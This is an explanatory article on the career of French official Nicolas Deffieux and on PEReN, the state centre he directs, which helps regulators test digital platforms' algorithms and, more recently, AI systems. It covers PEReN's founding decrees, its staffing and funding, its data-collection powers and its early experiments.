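# Nicolas Deffieux: career and direction of PEReN, France's digital regulation expertise centre

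## Education and work at two regulators, 2001–2020

French official Nicolas Deffieux spent nineteen years at the telecoms regulator Arcep and then the competition authority. On 1 October 2020 he became director of PEReN (Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique), a state service whose data scientists help French regulators examine digital platforms and, increasingly, AI systems. The post matters because regulators that cannot check how a platform's software behaves have to rely on the company's own account.

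Most public information about Nicolas Deffieux's career before 2012 comes from a short notice, *Nicolas Deffieux est nommé rapporteur général adjoint* (2012), which the Autorité de la concurrence, the competition authority, published on the day he started there. He has a diploma from ESSEC (École supérieure des sciences économiques et commerciales), a business school. He has another from ENSPTT (École nationale supérieure des postes et télécommunications), which trained senior officials for the post and telecoms administration and no longer exists. The notice gives no date for either diploma and lists no job before 2001.

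### Arcep and the price of a copper line

In 2001 Deffieux joined the ART, the telecoms regulator that took the name Arcep in 2005. His first post was "tarification du dégroupage", the pricing of unbundling, and his second was network economics. (In the English version of the notice, the Autorité de la concurrence's *1 October 2012* (2012), the first of these becomes "pricing issues", which loses the subject altogether.)

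Unbundling requires the owner of the local loop to rent its lines to competitors for a monthly fee. The local loop is the last stretch of a telephone network, from the exchange to the subscriber's home. A competitor puts its own equipment in the exchange and sells its own telephone and internet service over the rented line. In France, the local loop was a copper network that France Télécom, now Orange, had built while it held a monopoly. It covered 98% of the population, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 15-D-20 du 17 décembre 2015* (2015), and no rival had anything equivalent.

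The network's owner therefore rents lines to companies it competes with, and the rent largely determines who can compete. If the rent is too high, competitors cannot match the owner's retail prices and give up. If it is too low, the owner never recovers the cost of the network, and nobody has much reason to build a new one. Regulators usually set the rent close to the cost of the line, but that cost is hard to work out because the trenches may be decades old, each trench carries many lines, and the same technician may repair both the owner's lines and its competitors'.

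An example with invented figures shows how much the rent depends on this. A line costs €600 to build and lasts 25 years, and the regulator allows the owner a return of 10% a year on the money tied up in it. Recovering the €600 with that return takes equal yearly payments of 600 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻²⁵), or about €66, which is €5.51 a month. Upkeep of €36 a year adds €3.00 a month, bringing the rent to €8.51. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

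| Invented assumption | Capital, per month | Upkeep, per month | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €5.51 | €3.00 | €8.51 |
| Return of 7% instead of 10% | €4.29 | €3.00 | €7.29 |
| Owner has already recovered €400 of the €600 | €1.84 | €3.00 | €4.84 |
| Upkeep of €60 a year instead of €36 | €5.51 | €5.00 | €10.51 |

The regulator can work out a fair rate of return itself from financial markets, but it depends on the owner's books for the other two inputs: how much of the network the owner has already paid off, and how many of its technicians' hours belong to the copper lines. The owner gains from entries that raise the rent, and in the example these two alone move it between €4.84 and €10.51. A regulator can impose accounting rules, send in auditors or build its own engineering model of what an efficient network would cost, but the model also needs data from the company.

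The 2015 decision describes a real case of the same dependence, involving technical information rather than costs. Orange held the full records of the copper loop, notably in a database called 42C. For years, its sales staff for medium-sized and large businesses could get more of this information, and get it faster, than competitors who rented the lines. The competition authority gave Orange eighteen months to supply everyone with the information from the same sources and on the same terms. It also ordered Orange to give the staff of Arcep, which had by then regulated access to this network for well over a decade, any information they requested about how Orange's own sales teams accessed the records.

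Deffieux rose through the economic side of the regulator, becoming head of its unit for economic and competitive analysis in 2005, deputy to the director of economic affairs and foresight in 2008, and director in 2009. The 2012 notice lists only his titles and years and does not connect him with any particular tariff or decision. Option Finance's *Yann Guthmann*, a conference biography of an engineer and statistician who ran the directorate's cost and tariffs unit from 2010 to 2016, gives some idea of the directorate's work. Guthmann supervised models of fibre deployment and television broadcasting, a price index for mobile services and the regulator's geographic information system. The biography does not date these projects, and Deffieux was director for only about the first two years of that period.

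### Deputy general rapporteur from 2012

On 1 October 2012 Deffieux moved from Arcep to the competition authority, which investigates and punishes anticompetitive conduct across the whole economy. He succeeded Sébastien Soriano as deputy general rapporteur. Soriano had left in May to become chief of staff to Fleur Pellerin, the junior minister for small businesses, innovation and the digital economy, and later became president of Arcep.

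The general rapporteur, who heads the authority's investigators, chooses the deputies. *Article L461-4* of the Commercial Code, reproduced on the website French Business Law, sets this rule and requires the decision to appear in the Official Journal. Virginie Beaumeunier, general rapporteur at the time, therefore formally appointed Deffieux and put him in charge of the unit called "concurrence 2", or Antitrust Unit 2 in the authority's English. The authority's notice links to the Official Journal decision.

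At the Autorité de la concurrence, the people who investigate a case do not decide it, and this separation determines what such a post involves. The authority's *Organigramme* shows the investigators working under the general rapporteur, while the legal and communications departments report to the president. Case officers, called rapporteurs, gather the evidence and draft the statement of objections, the formal list of accusations sent to the company. The general rapporteur assigns their cases and is responsible for the quality of what they write. Another article of the code, on French Business Law's site, allows the general rapporteur to delegate any of these powers to a deputy. A deputy in charge of a unit is in practice the senior investigator on its cases. At the hearing, the rapporteur presents the case and the deputy also speaks. Members of the board then decide whether the company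 broke the law and what it must pay.

The Orange case of 2015 shows the sequence over seven years:

- Bouygues Telecom complained in April 2008 and SFR in August 2010, both about Orange's conduct towards business customers. In September 2010 a deputy general rapporteur merged the two investigations.
- In December 2010 investigators searched several Orange offices, with a judge's authorisation.
- Arcep gave its opinion in June 2013.
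- In November 2015 Orange agreed not to contest the objections. There were four: the unequal access to copper-loop information, two loyalty schemes for mobile customers, and a discount on private networks for companies that gave Orange all their sites.
- The general rapporteur proposed a fine of no more than €350 million. The board weighed the gravity of the conduct, the harm and Orange's earlier offences, and in December 2015 set the fine at exactly €350 million.

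It is unclear whether Deffieux worked on the case. He was in post for the last three of those years, and the subject was close to his work at Arcep, but the decision does not name the "deputy general rapporteur" who spoke at the hearings of November 2015.

When the authority announced his successor, it described concurrence 2 as the unit for telecoms and digital cases, especially online advertising (Autorité de la concurrence (2020)). The 2012 notice does not list the sectors the unit covered when he took it over, so digital cases may have been added later.

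### The Amadeus case against Google

His name appears on one decision, the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 19-MC-01 du 31 janvier 2019*, on a complaint against Google by Amadeus, a directory enquiries company in Toulouse (not the travel-booking group). Amadeus charged callers to its 118 001 number €2.99 to connect and €2.99 for every minute after that. Almost all its callers came through advertisements on Google's search pages. In 2017 it took in about €12.5 million and spent about €9.1 million of that on Google Ads.

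In January 2018 Google suspended several of Amadeus's advertising accounts, and from then on it refused most of the company's advertisements. Amadeus complained in May. Its turnover fell by 90% between 2017 and 2018, and by August 2018 it had lost more than €390,000. It asked for interim measures, which are orders that protect a complainant while the full investigation continues. The authority can impose them without finding that Google broke the law, as long as the conduct is likely to prove unlawful and is doing serious and immediate harm.

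The board found that Google was dominant in search advertising in France because its search engine handled more than 90% of searches there. It also found that Google had cut Amadeus off without warning or a clear explanation of what Amadeus had done wrong, although Google's own sales staff had been closely involved in preparing the campaigns that Google then judged to be against its rules. Other directory services had been able to run advertisements with the same wording as those Google refused from Amadeus, which the board thought was likely to be discrimination.

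Google replied that the measures Amadeus wanted were disproportionate and would expose internet users to serious risk. The board partly agreed. It accepted that Google may set its own content rules, even stricter ones than the law requires to protect consumers, and it declined to order Google to restore the suspended accounts within 48 hours on pain of €10,000 a day. What it ordered was narrower:

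- Google had one month to define the vague terms in its rules for paid directory services, such as "misleading statements", with examples.
- It had to warn an advertiser in that sector before suspending an account, give reasons and leave time for a reply, except where there was danger to people or property or a serious breach of public order.
- It had two months to train the sales staff who advised these companies.
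- It had to review by hand the campaigns from those Amadeus accounts that were still open, and run the ones that complied.

The authority imposed no fine and continued investigating the complaint. The last page lists Clément Chazelas as the rapporteur who gave the oral report and Deffieux as the deputy general rapporteur who spoke. Isabelle de Silva, the authority's president, and two board members, Pierrette Pinot and Sandra Lagumina, decided the orders. Deffieux was on the side that investigated and argued the case.

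Deffieux should not be assumed to have worked on the other Google cases of the period. The best known concerned the same advertising rules. After a complaint by another company, Gibmedia, the authority fined Google €150 million because the rules were opaque and Google applied them inconsistently (Autorité de la concurrence, *regarding practices implemented in the sector of online search advertising sector* (2019)). The authority's summary does not name an investigator. When the authority ordered Google to negotiate payment with French press publishers in April 2020, the deputy general rapporteur who spoke was Lauriane Lépine-Sarandi (Autorité de la concurrence (2020)), so digital cases evidently did not all go through one deputy.

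### Leaving the independent authorities

Deffieux stayed at the competition authority for exactly eight years. That was not unusual. Umberto Berkani, who became general rapporteur in 2025, had earlier run concurrence 1 for eight years as a deputy, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. When Deffieux left for PEReN, at the economy ministry, Pascale Déchamps, a competition economist from the consultancy Oxera, took over his unit. The authority announced a start date of 18 January 2021.

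The move also took him into a different kind of institution, since both his previous employers were independent authorities, which decide cases without instructions from ministers. Arcep has that status, as the member of parliament Guillaume Lepers notes in *Communications électroniques et économie numérique* (2025), and the competition authority reports each year under the 2017 law on such bodies (Autorité de la concurrence, *Annexe du rapport annuel 2025*, 2026).

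Politicians still have a say in who runs the two regulators. The economy minister appoints the competition authority's general rapporteur after the board gives its opinion. The President of the Republic nominates the head of Arcep, and a parliamentary committee questions the candidate before the appointment, as it did with Laure de La Raudière (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 33*, 2021). But Arcep's president serves a single six-year term, so a government cannot offer or withhold reappointment. Individual cases have a comparable safeguard. At the Amadeus hearing, a government commissioner had the right to speak but was not one of the three people who decided the case.

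The director of a ministry service answers to ministers, who can set the service's priorities and give it instructions. The service has no board of its own to rule on what a company has done.

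## The creation of PEReN and the appointment of its director, 2018–2020

French regulators learned how a large platform worked mostly from the platform itself. They read what it published, such as transparency reports, and sent it questionnaires. When that was not enough, some could hold hearings, compel answers or search offices. Deffieux described these methods in his introduction to PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2021*. He saw no particular reason to suspect companies of deliberately giving regulators false answers, but wrote that they could make mistakes and might occasionally hide an illegal practice if they knew they were being watched. He gave the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

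Regulators also had trouble judging technical arguments. If a platform's engineers say a proposed rule cannot work, a regulator's lawyers and economists may be unable to tell whether that is true. Deffieux accepted that a company may oppose a rule for its own reasons, but not that it should present them as engineering constraints. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° AC156* (2021), an amendment to a bill on culture and digital media, the government described regulators as increasingly dependent on the platforms' goodwill.

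Data scientists can reduce this dependence with a black-box test, which checks an algorithm by sending it inputs and studying its outputs, without access to its code. EU rules require platforms to publish the main factors that determine how they rank the businesses they list. If a marketplace leaves delivery time off its list of factors, a tester could compare offers that differ only in delivery time. If the faster ones consistently rank higher, the list is probably incomplete. The test does not explain the whole algorithm, but it gives the regulator a reason to ask further questions. Deffieux also wanted to use such tests to detect discrimination by gender or religion, and to identify dominant platforms that favour their own services.

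### From a public consultation to the regulators' own teams

PEReN traces its origins to work since 2018 on "nouvelles régulations numériques" (new forms of digital regulation). This was also the name of a national consultation that Mounir Mahjoubi, the junior minister for digital affairs, opened for the government in July 2018. On 5 July, the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), a government advisory council with thirty newly appointed volunteer members, announced that it would organise the launch (CNNum, 2018).

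The main administrations involved in digital policy gave their views from September 2018, and the public did so from January 2019. CNNum (2019) listed six themes: illegal content, competition rules and economic regulation, a digital observatory, the protection of platform workers, data of general interest, and excessive screen time. The list did not include a shared team of data scientists, although the observatory was fairly close to that idea.

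By early 2020 regulators were building their own teams. On 9 January the competition authority, where Deffieux still worked, announced a digital economy unit to help with its investigations (*Autorité de la concurrence's L’Autorité crée un service de l’économie numérique (2020)*). The authority planned to recruit engineers, lawyers, economists and data scientists, but the unit started with four posts, including its head. If every regulator did the same, each would have a handful of specialists and would compete with the others for scarce recruits.

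On 2 March 2020 the presidents of Arcep and the broadcasting regulator, the CSA (Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel), signed an agreement to set up a joint digital unit. Sébastien Soriano, Deffieux's predecessor at the competition authority, signed for Arcep. The unit's remit, set out in Arcep and CSA's *Convention entre le Conseil supérieur de l’audiovisuel (CSA) et l’Autorité de régulation* (2020), overlapped heavily with what PEReN would do. It included collecting data from platforms, analysing and testing their algorithms, and studying how they open their APIs, the interfaces through which outside software can request data. Other authorities could join by separate agreement.

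The joint unit had no permanent staff, however. The two regulators lent it people, and their directors general appointed a coordinator for one year. Its first programme was also more modest than its remit. According to Arcep and CSA's *Session commune des collèges pléniers de l’Arcep et du CSA* (2020), the two boards approved four kinds of work on 7 October 2020:

- studies of subscription video, the environmental impact of distributing audiovisual content, and the economics of algorithmic recommendation
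- public reference data on digital habits and on devices such as smartphones and connected speakers
- workshops for the two regulators' staff
- work on protecting children from online pornography, including monthly meetings with the companies and associations that had signed a set of commitments.

In their *Programme de travail 2020* (2020), Arcep and the CSA still expected this work to help them design new tools, but none of the projects they announced tested a platform's algorithm. By then the government had set up a separate service whose specialists could run such tests full time.

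### The decree of 31 August 2020

The government created PEReN by decree no. 2020-1102 of 31 August 2020. The Prime Minister and the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs signed it, according to *For regulating or supervising, technical competence is required*, a commentary by the law professor Marie-Anne Frison-Roche (2020).

The decree's title gives PEReN's legal form as a *service à compétence nationale* (national-competence service), a government unit whose remit covers the whole country. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2015-510 du 7 mai 2015* (2015), which sets out how the State's civil administration is organised, groups such services with the ministries' central departments, under the authority of ministers.

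PEReN's main task was to give "State services" technical help with computing, data science and algorithms when they inspect, investigate or study digital platforms. The decree also gave it the job of running a network of public-sector experts and helping administrations and researchers share what they know.

Each year PEReN has to submit a work programme to its ministers for approval. It first asks each partner administration what it needs, then brings the partners together to discuss priorities. PEReN weighs the work a project would take against its value to the partner, and checks that the project is technically feasible and legally sound. It prefers projects that several administrations can use. The ministers' approval is the clearest difference from the Arcep–CSA unit, where the regulators' own boards made the final decision.

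| | Arcep–CSA joint unit | PEReN |
|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Agreement between the regulators, 2 March 2020 | Government decree, 31 August 2020 |
| Who is in charge | The two regulators' directors general | Three ministers |
| Head | Coordinator, appointed for one year | Director |
| Staff | On loan from the regulators | Its own |
| Who approves the yearly programme | The boards of both regulators | The three ministers |

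### Three ministers and one directorate

The ministers responsible for the economy, communication and digital affairs share authority over PEReN. The communication brief belongs to the culture minister, and in its 2021 amendment the government listed the three as economy, culture and digital.

In French government titles, "communication" means broadcasting and other media, while "communications électroniques" means telecoms. Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs when PEReN opened its new offices in July 2021, had "communications électroniques" in his title, so readers could easily think he held both briefs. The culture ministry has its own reasons to be involved, since one of its directorates drafts the rules on broadcasting and handles the ministry's policy on platforms, according to *Gouvernance et coordination des instances nationales de régulation du numérique*, an official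 report on how France organises digital regulation.

The DGE (Direction générale des entreprises), the economy ministry's directorate for business, handles PEReN's administration and finances and pays for its staff and premises. This does not make it a fourth authority over PEReN's work, but it is not neutral either, since it also makes policy on platforms. It contributed to the EU's two main laws on them, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and it leads the French ministries' joint task force on the subject.

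### A service that cannot punish anyone

PEReN can advise regulators, build tools for them, or join meetings with a platform's engineers. It cannot open a case against a company, find that the company broke the law, or fine it. If one of PEReN's tests suggests that a marketplace favours its own products, it is still up to the competition authority to investigate and decide.

Deffieux presented PEReN's lack of regulatory powers as an advantage, because it could work for all the existing regulators at once instead of competing with them for jurisdiction. He gave the example of its later work on Privacy Sandbox, Google's project to replace the cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites. PEReN led a working group that gave every administration the same detailed technical analysis. Each administration then decided whether the project was legal within its own field, and didn't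 have to share its view.

Privacy Sandbox raised questions of both competition and data protection, and it would have been wasteful for each regulator to analyse the same software separately. That is a good practical reason for a shared technical service to have no power to punish, but not for it to answer to ministers.

### Objections to putting it under ministers

One member of parliament, Frédérique Dumas, complained about the plan before PEReN existed. On 4 March 2020, two days after Arcep and the CSA signed their agreement, a committee was discussing a broadcasting bill that would merge the CSA with Hadopi, the anti-piracy authority. Dumas objected that the resources conceded so far in the bill would go to "un pôle numérique à Bercy", a digital centre at the economy ministry, rather than to the independent authorities (Assemblée nationale). She did not name PEReN, but the description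 fits. She made the remark in passing during a debate on whether the new regulator should have to hear everyone who asked for a hearing, and the committee did not discuss it.

Frison-Roche welcomed the government's recognition that regulating digital companies takes technical skill and that it made sense to pool that skill. But she read "State services" as excluding the independent regulators and the courts, so she wondered who would benefit apart from the legislator and a few officials. She also thought that working for regulators independent of the State could put PEReN in a conflict of interest. She proposed placing it under the regulators and supervisors, so that they and judges could consult it.

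The government had intended access to PEReN to be less restricted than Frison-Roche feared. The broadcasting bill already contained a provision allowing independent authorities to use the expertise of a state service, and the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws, had approved it. But the bill stalled that spring, so PEReN was created before Parliament had passed the provision. In practice, PEReN counted independent authorities among its partners from the start. Frison-Roche had still identified a real gap in the legal basis, which the government thought weak enough to bring the provision back in 2021.

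Her point about control is harder to answer. Because ministers approve the work programme, they could in principle exclude a project that a regulator wants, perhaps one about a company that the government hopes will invest in France. The regulator could still investigate with its own specialists, but in 2020 it probably had very few. The 2021 amendment offered a partial safeguard by allowing an agreement between PEReN and a regulator to place named PEReN staff under that regulator's authority while they worked for it. This protects a project from interference once it has started, but does not prevent ministers from leaving it out of the programme.

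### The director arrives

Deffieux took office on 1 October 2020, a month after the decree. The service had already held its first joint meeting with partner administrations on 9 September, while he was still at the competition authority. The chronology in PEReN's report does not identify who led that meeting or the preparatory phase before it. It also omits Deffieux's appointment, including who signed it and the length of his term.

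Deffieux had worked at two of the regulators that PEReN was supposed to help. This was useful because PEReN could not order anyone to cooperate and had to persuade regulators that a ministry unit was worth working with. He was not a data scientist, and the people he hired would do the technical work.

PEReN had seven staff by the end of the year. It met its partners again on 18 December, and in January 2021 the three ministers approved its first yearly programme of about twenty projects. Some came from the independent regulators that Frison-Roche had expected the decree to shut out. The CSA wanted to measure how well social networks' moderation tools worked and how prominently search engines displayed different content. Hadopi wanted to find out how much and what kind of content on platforms earned money, and to trace the advertising revenue of sites that hosted copyrighted works without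 permission.

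## PEReN's staff, budget and legal powers from 2021

PEReN started 2021 with seven staff and about twenty projects to deliver. It hired quickly over the next two years, but ministries and regulators asked for more work than it could take on.

| | Staff | Projects that year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 7 people | – |
| End of 2021 | 16 people (15.5 FTE) | 25 |
| End of 2022 | 20 FTE | 70 |
| 2023 | Ceiling of 25 FTE | About 70 |

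PEReN's staff ceiling was 20 full-time equivalents in 2022, and PEReN reached it at the end of that year. The ceiling rose to 25 in 2023, mainly for work on generative AI, and PEReN hoped to fill the new posts by that autumn, according to its *Rapport d’activité 2022*. It is unclear whether it did, because the *Rapport d’activité 2023* shows staff growth only as an index.

Most of the recruits were data scientists and developers with doctorates or engineering degrees. In 2021 PEReN also hired someone to run and secure its computer systems. Its hiring plans for 2022 included two data scientists specialising in image recognition, a developer to build dashboards for regulators, and an organiser for the network of public-sector experts provided for in the 2020 decree. Recruitment was difficult because many other employers wanted the same people. PEReN hoped that a January 2024 government circular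 on pay for digital specialists would help.

The number of projects nearly tripled between 2021 and 2022, while staff grew by a quarter. Deffieux took the growth in projects as a sign that other administrations valued the service. But the project counts are not quite comparable, because PEReN counts a long project again in each year it runs, as it did with its analysis of Google's Privacy Sandbox. The 2022 list also includes a seminar series and a public event.

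PEReN's workload was still heavy. In 2021, 14 of its 25 projects ran late or changed in size, though it abandoned none. From 2022 it had to ration its time. It tried to balance its work between partners, gave more weight to projects that needed advanced techniques, and kept some capacity for urgent requests. Because PEReN could no longer do everything, the ministers' yearly approval of its programme became more important.

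### A service without its own budget line

In 2021 PEReN spent €130,000, mostly from a ministry modernisation fund and the national recovery plan, France Relance. This excludes pay and premises, which the DGE covered. The full cost was much higher, since sixteen salaries alone would come to several times €130,000.

The start-up grants did not last, and by the time of its 2022 report PEReN had no budget line of its own. The DGE was paying its running costs as well as its staff. PEReN asked for its own resources to guarantee its work, and repeated the request in almost the same words a year later, in July 2024, so it had evidently not succeeded by then. Until it has its own budget, PEReN depends on funding from the DGE, which also makes policy on platforms.

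PEReN kept its equipment costs low. It bought its own servers in June 2021 and has used only open-source software, with some refurbished hardware. Its data scientists share graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. The system can handle about 90% of their regular needs, and they use public machines such as the Jean Zay supercomputer for the rest. PEReN does all its development without subcontractors, which keeps the expertise inside the State and lets partners use the finished tools at no extra cost.

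### Platforms that refused to cooperate

For much of its work, PEReN needs information that anyone can see on a website or app, such as prices, search results and recommended videos. It collects this data by scraping, in which software opens pages and records what they show, or by requesting it through a platform's API.

Platforms could block both methods. In its June 2021 amendment, the government told the Assemblée nationale that platforms' terms of use banned scraping and that one platform had refused PEReN access to the API it had opened to academic researchers. PEReN had no legal way to overcome these restrictions, even when the data were public. It warned in its 2021 report that such refusals could stop a project or leave regulators with unsuitable tools.

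The amendment became article 36 of the law of 25 October 2021 (Journal officiel, *Loi n° 2021-1382 du 25 octobre 2021*, 2021). The article closed the gap Frison-Roche had noticed in the founding decree by allowing independent authorities to sign agreements with PEReN and send it their documents and data. It also let PEReN carry out public research on its own initiative.

The most unusual part was the experimentation power, which lets PEReN collect publicly accessible platform data to design and test regulatory tools. "Publicly accessible" includes pages that require an account, but not private data held by the platform. For these experiments, a platform could no longer cite its terms of use to object, limit how much PEReN extracted from a public database, or deny it access to an API that was open to others.

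The power came with several limits:

- PEReN may not use facial recognition.
- It may collect only what it strictly needs, and must respect users' rights and the security of the platform's service.
- It must destroy the data when the work ends, and no later than nine months after collecting them.
- Parliament and the CNIL, the data protection authority, must receive an evaluation each year that describes the data collected and the results.

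The ban on facial recognition, the security condition and the yearly evaluation were added to the text after the government's amendment, as the bill went through Parliament.

When an experiment ends, PEReN can give a regulator the tool but none of the data, so the regulator has to collect fresh data under its own powers. The government described the experimental data as test samples that would never be used to hold a company or a person responsible. Without this ban on sharing data, a regulator could have bypassed the safeguards in its own procedures by using PEReN to gather evidence that a platform had no right to withhold.

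PEReN can still help directly with an investigation, but then the regulator's rules apply. In 2021 it provided the competition authority with software, computing time and one of its staff, whom the authority appointed as an outside rapporteur.

### The decree of April 2022

Article 36 referred to a state service that a decree would designate, and decree no. 2022-603 of 21 April 2022 designated PEReN. The decree also listed the independent authorities that could use the service. They included the competition authority, the CNIL and Arcom, the regulator formed when the 2021 law merged the CSA and Hadopi. According to PEReN, all the listed authorities used the service that year.

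The seven agreements that PEReN signed in 2021 took an average of 120 days each to negotiate, and the shared work under each one could not properly begin until it was signed.

The decree also requires PEReN to tell a platform about any data collection planned for an experiment and ask for its comments, for example on the security of its service, the use of its API or known flaws in the data. The platform has six weeks to reply, and PEReN must take its comments into account. The French government described these rules in a notice to the European Commission, *Entwurf eines Dekrets zur Änderung des Dekrets Nr. 2022-603* (2025). Neither the Commission nor any other member state commented on the 2022 decree before France adopted it.

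### Deffieux's case for checks without the platform's help

In his introduction to the 2021 report, Deffieux argued that the State should be able to check platforms without warning and without their help. As his Volkswagen example showed, a company can prepare for a routine inspection. A questionnaire also reveals exactly what the regulator wants to know, while software that behaves like an ordinary customer is harder to spot.

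He also wanted regulators to watch platforms more continuously so they could open investigations sooner. PEReN's tools would run a first check and collect clues, and the regulator would decide whether there had been a breach.

The experimentation power does not allow the unannounced checks that Deffieux wanted. A platform that receives six weeks' notice could behave better while PEReN is collecting data, much as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. This matters less for an experiment, which is meant to find out whether a tool works. A regulator that later uses the finished tool can check a platform without warning only if its own powers allow it.

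### Testing a pricing algorithm from outside

Black-box testing was among PEReN's first research projects. In 2021 it worked on this with Regalia, an algorithm research team at Inria, the French computer science institute. They began with a pricing algorithm and artificial data, which lets researchers compare a test's result with the correct answer. PEReN reported that the method could identify the factors behind a price, including hidden ones.

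In an invented example, a delivery company states publicly that distance is the only factor in its fees. At three in the afternoon, a tester gets quotes of €3.50 for 3 km and €5.00 for 6 km, which fits a charge of €2.00 plus €0.50 per kilometre. At eight in the evening, the 3 km trip costs €4.55, or 30% more. The fee therefore also depends on something the company has not disclosed, perhaps the hour or the number of people ordering.

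The number of requests grows quickly with more factors. Testing every combination of ten values for each of four factors would take 10,000 requests, which could strain the service and alert the platform. In a 2022 experiment, PEReN therefore developed software that needs fewer requests because it adjusts them automatically as it goes. The software could also handle surge pricing, where fees rise with demand. PEReN thought the method could eventually check whether platforms' published ranking factors are accurate, as EU rules require. The experiment produced software components but no findings about any company.

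### The filter-bubble prototype

PEReN launched five experiments in the summer of 2022. In one, it tried to detect filter bubbles on a video platform. A filter bubble forms when a recommendation algorithm learns what a user likes and then shows almost nothing else. PEReN did not regard this as harmful in itself, but on sensitive subjects a filter bubble can reinforce what people already believe.

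The prototype worked in three steps:

1. Software simulated a user of the platform's mobile app and watched videos according to preferences that PEReN had set.
2. The tool took keywords from the written description of each recommended video and used them to work out its subject.
3. It then compared the subjects with the simulated user's viewing history. If a subject became much more common after the user had watched videos about it, a bubble might be forming.

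PEReN chose not to store the videos or analyse their content. This kept the amount of data small, in line with a law that allowed it to collect only what it strictly needed.

The first step worked and gave PEReN a tool for collecting data from mobile apps. The second did not work well enough, because on many platforms people write descriptions to help others find a video, and these may not summarise its content. If a cooking video and a political speech were both labelled "trending", the tool could count them as the same subject and report a bubble that does not exist. It could also miss a real bubble if two videos promoting the same extreme diet were labelled "summer" and "motivation", because they would look unrelated.

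PEReN concluded that it needed to analyse the images and the soundtrack. In 2023 it continued the work as a public research project using the videos themselves, and presented it at the launch of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the European Commission's technical service for examining platforms.

The other four experiments had mixed results too. A tool for tracking prices and delivery times on online marketplaces worked, and so did the black-box software. PEReN also created artificial user profiles for testing personalised services, but the code depended so heavily on each platform that the centre could not build one set for everyone.

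The fifth experiment examined whether route planners send drivers along main or secondary roads, which matters under a 2021 climate law. PEReN wrote in its report that it had validated all the software components, but wrote in the final summary that there was too little data to develop the part that would check whether the planners complied with the law.

### Wider powers and a softer duty for platforms

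The law of 21 May 2024 on securing and regulating the digital space (known as SREN) widened PEReN's remit, which under the 2021 law had covered online platforms as defined in the Consumer Code. The remit now covers the ten types of service in the EU's Digital Markets Act, including operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, as well as other online services that use algorithms to process content, goods or services. The 2024 law also extended experiments to providers of AI systems.

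PEReN had been free to do research since 2021, but its express right to scrape platforms applied only to experiments. The 2024 law also extended that right to research projects, including work on the systemic risks from large platforms that the Digital Services Act covers. Research data can be kept for up to five years, which makes it possible to follow an algorithm over time, whereas nine months is too short.

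| | Work for a partner | Experiment | Public research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A ministry or regulator | PEReN | PEReN |
| Basis for using data | The agreement and the partner's own powers | PEReN's right to collect public data | The same right, since the 2024 law |
| Latest date for destroying collected data | No general limit in article 36 | Nine months | Five years |
| What others can receive | Help, tools and analysis | The tool, without the data | Published findings |

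The same law weakened the wording on platforms' duties. Under the 2021 text, they could not refuse PEReN access to an API that was open to others. The 2024 text allows PEReN to collect data regardless of a platform's terms of use or licences. In its notice to the European Commission, the French government said the old wording might have suggested an obligation on companies. PEReN can therefore still ignore a ban on scraping, but it is less clear that a platform has to give it an API key, even though a refusal of API access was one of the reasons for the 2021 law.

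The new research rules needed a decree, which took another fifteen months. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2025-856 du 27 août 2025* (2025) applied the existing collection procedure and safeguards to research and the wider range of services, after an opinion from the CNIL. It also changed "il informe" (shall inform) to "il peut informer" (may inform) in the article on PEReN's exchanges with companies. The change probably concerns the companies' replies, since the government had told Brussels that companies did not have to answer PEReN's questions.

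The 2024 law also lets Arcom, which coordinates enforcement of the Digital Services Act in France, ask PEReN for technical help. PEReN says it does this work "en toute indépendance" (in full independence). This partly addresses Frison-Roche's worry about a ministry service working for independent regulators, but the promise covers only PEReN's help to Arcom as coordinator, and the three ministers still approve PEReN's yearly programme.

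A decree of April 2025 made PEReN a member of the new national network for coordinating digital regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2025-346 on the designation of state services*. The digital and culture ministers take turns chairing the network, which can ask PEReN for analysis.

### How far others confirm PEReN's success

PEReN writes its own activity reports, and Deffieux is their publication director. In the 2022 report, he wrote that the Conseil d'État's annual study on social networks attested to PEReN's success, but he did not quote the study or explain what it had assessed. PEReN's first experiments began only that summer, so a 2022 study could hardly have covered their results. He also cited the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which he said the Commission had based on a model similar to PEReN's. That suggests the idea appealed to others, but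 it is little evidence of how well PEReN worked.

The 2021 report quotes praise from four partners, including the competition authority, Deffieux's former employer. PEReN chose the quotations, so they are weak evidence. High demand for the tools is not conclusive either, because partners do not pay extra to use them.

It is more telling that other bodies used PEReN's work or sought more of it. The Centre national de la musique, a public body for the music industry, recommended PEReN's indicators for tracking fake plays on streaming services. The authority for relations between work platforms and their workers used a PEReN tool to find companies that should be included in its 2024 elections. The European Commission signed a cooperation agreement with PEReN in 2023 and renewed it the next year. Parliament received the first evaluation of the experiments in May 2023 and later widened PEReN's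 powers.

PEReN submitted that first evaluation itself, and it was not an outside audit. Article 36 requires an evaluation every year but does not specify who should write it.

There is also little public evidence of how PEReN's tools have affected the platforms. Neither its 2021 nor its 2022 report names a case in which a regulator used one of these tools to establish a breach. Such cases may exist, since PEReN leaves some confidential projects out of its reports.

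## Deffieux and PEReN's move into AI evaluation, 2021–2026

Deffieux argued for extending PEReN's work to AI in his signed introduction to its 2021 report. He wrote the introduction in the spring or summer of 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. Platforms already relied heavily on AI, he wrote, so the two subjects were closely connected. AI would also spread into more and more areas, so many regulators would need the same technical help. In his view, the idea of one technical team shared between administrations "se transpose parfaitement à l'IA" (carries over perfectly to AI).

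The argument assumes that different regulators have similar technical problems. Deffieux said in 2025, in testimony published in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs* (2025), that the laws may differ greatly but the computing or the mathematics can be the same. This is plausible for a tool that sends a chatbot thousands of questions and records the answers. It is less plausible for judging the answers, because regulators would still need their own experts: a doctor to decide whether medical advice is dangerous, and a lawyer or a teacher for other subjects.

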